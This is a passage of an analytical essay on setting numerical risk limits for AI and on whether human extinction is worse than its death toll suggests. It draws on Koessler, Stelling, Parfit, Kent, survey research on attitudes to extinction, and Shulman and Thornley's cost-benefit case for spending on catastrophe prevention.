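Russell has asked governments to "set acceptable levels of risk for each type of consequence", according to NDTV's *"Chernobyl-Scale Disaster" Warning In AI Guru Stuart Russell's Note To World*. AI rules so far mostly rely on other kinds of threshold. The European Union's AI Act, for example, uses what Koessler and colleagues call a compute threshold, placing stricter duties on the makers of general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 computing operations. Compute is easy to measure but is a poor guide to danger, so they recommend using it only as a first filter for deciding which models need closer study. A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, such as giving useful help to somebody who wants to make a biological weapon. A risk threshold sets the highest acceptable probability of a given harm.

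Koessler and colleagues argue that AI needs risk thresholds because other kinds of threshold can't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A company that sets its limit in advance is less able to justify raising it when a valuable product is ready. A common limit also helps direct safety spending where it prevents the most harm. And because the limit applies to the outcome, it doesn't tie companies to specific safety measures that may prove wrong.

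Koessler and colleagues also raise serious objections to relying on such limits. Estimates of AI risk are still very unreliable, and a company that must stay below a limit has a reason to produce a low estimate. A general-purpose system can also do good and harm in so many ways that it is difficult to say which harms to count. Somebody must also decide how to weigh harms against benefits, how much the cost of precautions should matter, and how to handle uncertainty in all of these. Koessler and colleagues think regulators have the most legitimate claim to do so.

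Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds mainly to set capability thresholds, much as American nuclear regulators use them to work out which safety measures are adequate. Suppose the limit for an attack that kills 1,000 people is 1 in 100,000 per year, and analysts expect ten people a year to try to carry one out with a model's help. The chance that the model enables each of them to succeed must then stay below about one in a million. Analysts would estimate which capabilities would raise the chance to that level, and the company would test the model for those capabilities and add safeguards when they appeared. The researchers still want the risk threshold to inform the decision without determining it, at least until the estimates improve.

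The same caution applies to the ratios for extinction. If no one can yet calculate the risk well enough to license a model on that basis, a ratio of 7 is too small to show whether AI is within the British limit for the public. A ratio of 690 is stronger evidence that AI exceeds a limit, because the estimate would have to be hundreds of times too high for AI to be within it.

At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen companies promised to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless adequately mitigated. The companies could define these thresholds by capabilities instead of probabilities. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) assessed the documents that twelve companies had published against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic,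 with a median of 18%.

All twelve companies scored below 25% on defining a risk tolerance, meaning the greatest risk the company will accept, stated as a probability and a severity. Many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without any measurable condition. Several judged their risk against that of competitors, which could let standards slip across the whole industry. Stelling and colleagues point out that a company without a stated tolerance still has an implicit one, because its choice of precautions reflects how much risk it accepts. Outsiders can't see what that tolerance is or notice when it rises.

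These scores measure what companies had written down in 2025, not how they behaved, and the researchers acknowledge that scoring involves judgement. Low scores also partly reflect how young the field is. But a company that adopted its peers' best practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the immaturity of risk estimation doesn't explain the whole shortfall.

Legislators have not set numerical limits on AI risk. The EU's AI Act requires precautions proportionate to the severity and probability of the risk, but gives no figure for either. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act define the disasters they cover partly by a number of casualties, but don't set a probability above which a developer must stop. On an F-N graph, each state law would fix a value of N but not of F. HSE's rule about 50 deaths is usable as a limit only because it also gives a frequency, once in 5,000 years.

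SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million each time a developer violates its own, though Stelling and colleagues find it legally unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to stay vague, because a court could hold a developer to a published limit of one in a million per year much more easily than to a promise to keep risks "acceptable".

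## Why the converted figures may understate the loss

Expected deaths, individual risk and F-N curves all represent human extinction as an ordinary disaster with an extremely high death toll. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that most of the loss was not in the number of deaths. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he compares three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of the world's people, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. He says most people believe the greater difference is between peace and the first war, but he thought the difference between the two wars was very much greater.

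That difference is tiny on all three measures. With 8.3 billion people alive, the second war kills 83 million more than the first, or 1% more. If the running example's 5% were the probability of the first war instead of extinction, each person's yearly risk would be 6.86 x 10^-4 instead of 6.93 x 10^-4. On an F-N graph with two centimetres for every tenfold increase in deaths, the end of the curve would move by less than a tenth of a millimetre.

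Scale aversion hardly changes this. If harm grows with the square of the death toll, as the Dutch limit line implies, the second war is 2% worse than the first. For the last step to outweigh the first, harm would have to grow with roughly the 69th power of the death toll. An accident that killed two people would then be about 6 x 10^20 times as bad as one that killed one. Nobody believes that, so anyone who agrees with Parfit must be counting something other than deaths.

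### What the last 1% would take away

Parfit points out that the Earth should stay habitable for at least another billion years, while civilisation began only a few thousand years ago. If that whole possible history were compressed into a day, everything so far would take a fraction of a second. He thought this would lead two groups of people with very different values to accept his view.

The first group is the classical utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of happiness. For them, extinction is terrible because it prevents an enormous number of happy lives. The second group sees little value in a mere sum of happiness and cares more about science, the arts and progress towards a just world. Extinction would end all three, probably long before they reached their highest achievements. Parfit's example was non-religious ethics. He thought it had the furthest to go because many people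 had studied it systematically only since about 1960.

Concern for human achievements can also include past ones. Kent thinks our lives have value largely because they form part of an ongoing history. He notes that the destruction of the Earth would leave almost no record of human culture except a few spacecraft and some fading radio signals. If humans went extinct but the planet stayed intact, the libraries would survive, but nobody would be left to read the books or continue the work.

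The future lives that extinction would prevent can be counted, at least roughly, and added to the deaths. The end of science or music has no comparable unit, and it isn't obviously twice as bad if humanity would otherwise have lasted twice as long. It can support the judgement that extinction is worse than its death toll suggests, but it doesn't tell us how much to multiply that toll by.

In both cases, the contrast between the two wars depends on whether the survivors recover. The first war would leave 83 million people. If their numbers grew by 1% a year, the population would return to 8.3 billion in about 460 years, a trivial delay in a billion-year history. But the survivors might never rebuild. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, describes a war or pandemic after which a much smaller humanity lives at subsistence level and never regains advanced civilisation. She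 treats this outcome as potentially similar in scale to extinction.

Suppose the future is so valuable that the deaths themselves hardly affect the comparison, and let q be the chance of a full recovery after a war that kills 99% of people. That war destroys a share 1 - q of the future's expected value, and killing the last 1% destroys the remaining q. Killing the last 1% is therefore the greater loss only if q is above one half. If q is 90%, it is nine times as great, which fits Parfit's "very much greater". If q is 30%, the war that kills 99% destroys 70% of the future's expected value, so its death toll understates the loss too.

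### Counting the lives that nobody would live

Kent made a deliberately crude estimate of the future lives that would be lost. He assumed that humanity would otherwise survive for the billion years the Earth has left, with a constant population of 10 billion, lives of 100 years and a quality of life at least as good as today's. This gives 10^10 × 10^9 / 10^2 = 10^17 lives, ten million times the number of people alive. His limit for an acceptable risk was well below 10^-15 per year when he counted only deaths, and it falls to well below 10^-22 per year when future lives are included. The risk in the running example is about 7 × 10^18 times the latter figure.

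Kent left out settlement of other planets, which could make the total far larger. But he also counted the full billion years, although he assumed only a "reasonable chance" that humanity would survive that long. If that chance is 10%, the expected number of lives falls to about a tenth of his total.

The chance of surviving so long depends on what happens to the risk after 2100. If the running example's yearly rate never fell, humanity would last another 1,440 years on average. With 8.3 billion people living 100 years each, about 83 million new lives would begin each year, or 120 billion over that time. That is only 14 times the present population, so the factor of ten million requires the danger to be temporary. A forecaster may well believe it is, for instance if they expect people either to lose control of AI this century or to learn to control it for good.

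### Limits that depend on survivors

Even without counting unborn people, the comparison with safety limits may be too lenient. Regulators write those limits for accidents that leave people to find the cause, compensate the victims' families and tighten a limit that turns out to be too loose, whereas extinction would leave nobody to do these things.

Learning from accidents matters because risk estimates are often wrong. Suppose a country has 1,000 chemical sites, and engineers calculate that each just meets HSE's limit of one accident every 5,000 years that kills 50 or more people. The country should then have one such accident every five years. If the engineers have underestimated the risk by a factor of ten, it will have about ten in five years, and the regulator will discover the mistake.

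A similar mistake about extinction could go undetected until it was too late. If the true probability of extinction by 2100 were 50% rather than 5%, humanity would still have an even chance of surviving. The survivors would have learned little about which figure was right, because survival is less than twice as likely at 5% as at 50%. Smaller AI accidents could give better warning, but only if they had the same causes as the feared disaster.

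Compensation is a weaker part of the argument. The dead never receive it, and a large enough accident bankrupts the operator even if it kills far fewer people than extinction would. Still, the prospect of paying damages encourages a company to be careful, though this incentive stops growing once the damages exceed the company's assets.

Much of this would also be true of a war that killed 99% of people, since it would probably leave no functioning courts or safety regulators. This is therefore a reason not to apply industrial limits to any catastrophe on that scale, and it only partly explains why the last 1% should matter so much. It also doesn't establish how much stricter the limit should be. One cautious response is to require the upper end of the estimates to meet the limit, because nobody will be able to correct an estimate that was too low. The upper quartile of the AI experts' estimates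 in 2022, 12% by 2100, works out at about 17 times the British limit for the public, compared with seven times for the running example.

### What people think when asked

In 2003, Kent asked a version of Parfit's question, whether killing everyone would be far worse than killing almost everyone. He thought policy should follow the majority view, but that people had not debated the question enough for anyone to know what that view was.

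Schubert, Caviola and Faber (2019) tested this in *The Psychology of Existential Risk*. They asked people to rank three outcomes: no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of the world's population, and one that kills 100%. They used 80% instead of Parfit's 99% to make recovery more plausible. People who ranked no catastrophe best and extinction worst then said which difference was greater, the one between no catastrophe and 80% or the one between 80% and 100%. The researchers counted those who chose the second as finding extinction "uniquely bad".

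Each participant answered one randomly assigned version of the question. In one, the victims were zebras. In another, the catastrophe made people sterile instead of killing them. In a third, participants read a reminder that humanity could recover and have a long future unless everyone died. The last version described that future as very long and better than today "in every conceivable way", without wars, crime or depression.

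The table gives the share of people who found extinction uniquely bad, counting only those who ranked the outcomes in the expected order. The last column covers people who had named reducing existential risk as their most important cause.

| Version of the question | British public (1,251 people) | American public (855) | Oxford students (196) | Committed to reducing existential risk (71) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
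| Basic | 23% | 19% | 37% | 86% |
| Zebras | 44% | 35% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Sterilisation | 47% | 29% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Reminder of the long-term future | 50% | 39% | Not asked | Not asked |
| Very good future | 77% | 67% | 77% | 95% |

Without prompting, most people outside the last group disagreed with Parfit. Schubert and colleagues think this is because people focus on the immediate victims and neglect the long-term consequences. The zebra version supports the first part, since people presumably feel less strongly about dead zebras, and the reminder supports the second. People who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were also somewhat more likely to find extinction uniquely bad, so the researchers suggest that careful thought may lead people towards Parfit's view.

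The wording of the questions allows other explanations for the results. In the reminder, the researchers told participants which consequences to think about, and some may have taken that as a hint about the expected answer. In the version with a very good future, the researchers told participants that humanity would recover from the smaller catastrophe, so they didn't have to judge how likely that was. This version also described extinction as the permanent loss of all human knowledge and culture, so the 77% figure doesn't show whether people cared about the happy lives or about the culture.

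The percentages also exclude everyone who ranked the outcomes differently. Among all British participants, the share who found extinction uniquely bad rose from about a fifth in the basic version to two-thirds in the version with a very good future. The increase is still large, but about a third of participants did not accept Parfit's view even under the assumptions most favourable to it.

The sterilisation version shows most clearly what the three measures miss. If a catastrophe made everyone sterile but killed no one, humanity would die out within about a century. Expected deaths and individual risk would both be zero, and there would be nothing to plot on an F-N graph. Anyone who thinks this would be a disaster must accept that deaths are an incomplete measure of it, although they might be thinking mainly of the loneliness and hardship of the last generation. Among Americans, the share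 was only slightly higher in the sterilisation version than in the basic one, and the difference was not statistically significant.

Newer surveys found that most people think extinction would be bad but don't put preventing it first. Coleman, Caviola and colleagues (2026), in *Lay beliefs about the badness, likelihood, and importance of human extinction*, surveyed people in the United States and China between 2022 and 2024. About two-thirds in each country said that extinction in the next hundred years would be bad, and fewer than a tenth said it would be good. The reasons Americans endorsed most strongly were the loss of all human progress, a duty to protect future generations, and the pain of those who would die, and only the last concerns the victims themselves.

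When Americans ranked eight issues for society to prioritise, preventing extinction came sixth on average, below law and order but above transport. The median American thought the chance of extinction would have to reach 30% before preventing it became society's highest priority, and the median Chinese respondent said 40%. With today's population, a 30% chance of extinction amounts to about 2.5 billion expected deaths.

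These thresholds are too unstable to measure how much people value the future. In an experiment with 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked half of them how likely the death of everyone in a city of a million would have to be before preventing it became the top priority. That question lowered the median threshold for extinction from 20% to 9.5% but didn't change how people ranked extinction against healthcare or education. Training another group to multiply probabilities by consequences didn't change their priorities either.

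### Views on which the figures omit little

Kent himself raised the main philosophical difficulty, which is who would be harmed by the loss of future lives. It could be the people who never come to exist or those alive now, who lose their successors. He thought it was both, but conceded that each answer raises problems.

On a "person-affecting" view, an outcome can be bad only if it is bad for someone who exists or will exist, so people who never exist lose nothing. Contractualists hold that an act is wrong if somebody could reasonably object to the principle behind it. They can reach a similar conclusion, since a person who will never exist cannot object. Extinction is still wrong on these views, because it kills people and many of them might spend their last months in terror. The figure of 415 million expected deaths covers most of this harm, but not the suffering.

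Kent defends counting future lives partly by citing British guidelines on nuclear waste, which give people living at any time in the future at least as much protection as people alive now. But a philosopher who holds a person-affecting view can accept that rule, because it protects future people from harm if they exist and leaves open whether anyone has a duty to ensure that they do.

The end of human projects may still count as a harm to people alive today. Parfit discusses a theory on which a life goes worse if the person's strongest desires about it go unfulfilled, even after death. His example is a parent whose mistakes ruin the children's lives after the parent dies. On that theory, extinction harms everyone whose life's work depended on successors. This adds to the loss within a person-affecting view, but not by a factor of millions, since the total would only double if losing every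 such project were as bad as death.

Person-affecting views also face what Parfit called the Non-Identity Problem. A major energy policy affects who meets whom and when they have children, so after a few generations everyone alive will be someone who wouldn't have existed under a different policy. If the policy then causes a catastrophe, its victims can't complain that a different one would have been better for them. Almost everyone thinks choosing the dangerous policy is wrong in some way, but it is hard to explain why on a strict person-affecting view. Parfit found the problem so disturbing that he thought it would be better to conceal it from those deciding whether to expand nuclear energy.

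Parfit didn't think adding up happiness was satisfactory either. If only the total matters, a large enough population with lives barely worth living is better than a smaller one with excellent lives, which he called the Repugnant Conclusion. He looked for a theory that would avoid both problems and admitted he had not found one. His belief that the last 1% matters most therefore didn't come from a complete theory of what we owe to future people.

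Even someone who adds up happiness may doubt that extinction would be a great loss. Greaves notes that some philosophers give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and that others think humans do so much harm to animals that early extinction would be an improvement. She also argues that replacement by another species or by AI need not be a catastrophe from an impartial standpoint if the successors are as intelligent and as capable of well-being as humans. Such a replacement is a real possibility if AI causes the extinction, although nobody knows whether AI systems could have good lives. Successors with good lives would not make the killing of 8.3 billion people any less terrible, but they could replace some of the happiness that a utilitarian would otherwise count as lost.

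The converted figures therefore understate the loss only if extinction is bad for some reason beyond what it does to the people it kills. That reason could be the loss of unborn lives or, for those who reject that view, the end of human culture. The future must also be good on balance, with no equally valuable successor to humanity. The claim that the figures are too low by a factor of millions further assumes that unborn lives count about as much as present ones and that humanity will last for many millions of years if it survives the present danger. Parfit's contrast between the two wars adds the assumption that survivors would probably recover.

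### Whether the omission changes the decision

Shulman and Thornley (2024), in *How much should governments pay to prevent catastrophes?*, argue that the appeal to future generations is a poor guide for democratic policy because few voters could accept its conclusions. Giving future lives their full weight would justify extreme sacrifices now for minute reductions in the risk of extinction. Shulman and Thornley expect that in practice this would mean higher taxes, cuts to pensions and medical care, and very cautious regulation of new technology.

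Even if unborn lives are given a low weight, leaving them out can greatly understate the loss. If each of Kent's 10^17 future lives counted only a millionth as much as a present one, together they would still count as much as 100 billion people, 12 times the present population. Discounting future lives by a fixed percentage each year can reduce their total much further. Shulman and Thornley report that American agencies discount future costs and benefits at rates between 2% and 7% a year. At 3%, the 83 million lives beginning each year, continued for a billion years, would count as much as only 2.8 billion present lives, or a third of today's population. But a life beginning in 2300 would then count for less than a three-thousandth of one today. The agencies discount because money can earn a return elsewhere and people prefer benefits sooner, and neither is a reason to think that people born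 later matter less.

Shulman and Thornley avoid the dispute by counting mainly people alive today. They consider a ten-year package of American spending on pandemics, nuclear war and AI, which they expect to cost less than $400 billion. They assume it would lower the chance of a catastrophe killing at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points over the decade. In a world of 9 billion people, including 330 million Americans, this would save about 181,500 American lives on average. At $7 million per life, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, the benefit is $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% for ten years reduces it to $646 billion, still well above the cost.

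About 80% of the years of life saved would go to Americans who are already alive, so the package would be worth its cost even if only they were counted. Under assumptions Shulman and Thornley consider more reasonable, the benefits are over 20 times the costs. The size of the risk reduction is the least certain of these assumptions. They defend the 0.1 points as a low bar but don't calculate it from the effects of each measure.

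They put the cost of the AI part at up to $10 billion. With their most cautious value of a life and discount rate, that spending would pay for itself in American lives alone if it removed about 1/800 of the running example's risk over the decade. If the risk is instead the superforecasters' much lower estimate, the spending would have to remove about 1/60 of it. A government has little need to settle what unborn lives are worth when measures are this cheap.

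The value of the future could, however, decide whether an expensive measure is justified. Suppose that halting AI development for several years would cost Americans $10 trillion. On the same cautious assumptions, the halt would have to lower the chance of extinction in the next decade by 0.85 percentage points to pay for itself, which is more than the entire 0.69% risk in the running example. With the department's main figure of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, it would have to remove half the risk. Counting lives in other countries, or giving even modest weight to future generations, would make the halt much easier to justify.

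Shulman and Thornley expect such cases to matter less than they seem to, because the most effective measures are the ones that pass an ordinary cost-benefit test. Measures adopted later also have less risk left to remove. In their example, an engineered disease has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, so the total risk is 1%. Safer research would halve the first chance, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone would remove half a percentage point, but whichever is adopted second would remove only a quarter of a point.

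Shulman and Thornley accept one clear exception, refuges in which a small group could survive a catastrophe and rebuild. A refuge for 10,000 people that worked perfectly would prevent only 500 of the running example's 415 million expected deaths, so a regulator who counted only deaths would see little value in it. On Parfit's view, it could save almost everything that matters, provided that its occupants could recover and that whatever killed everyone else didn't reach them. Shulman and Thornley propose letting citizens decide what this is worth to them. If Americans were willing to pay an average of $5 a year each for the sake of future generations, the government could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges without asking anyone for extreme sacrifices.
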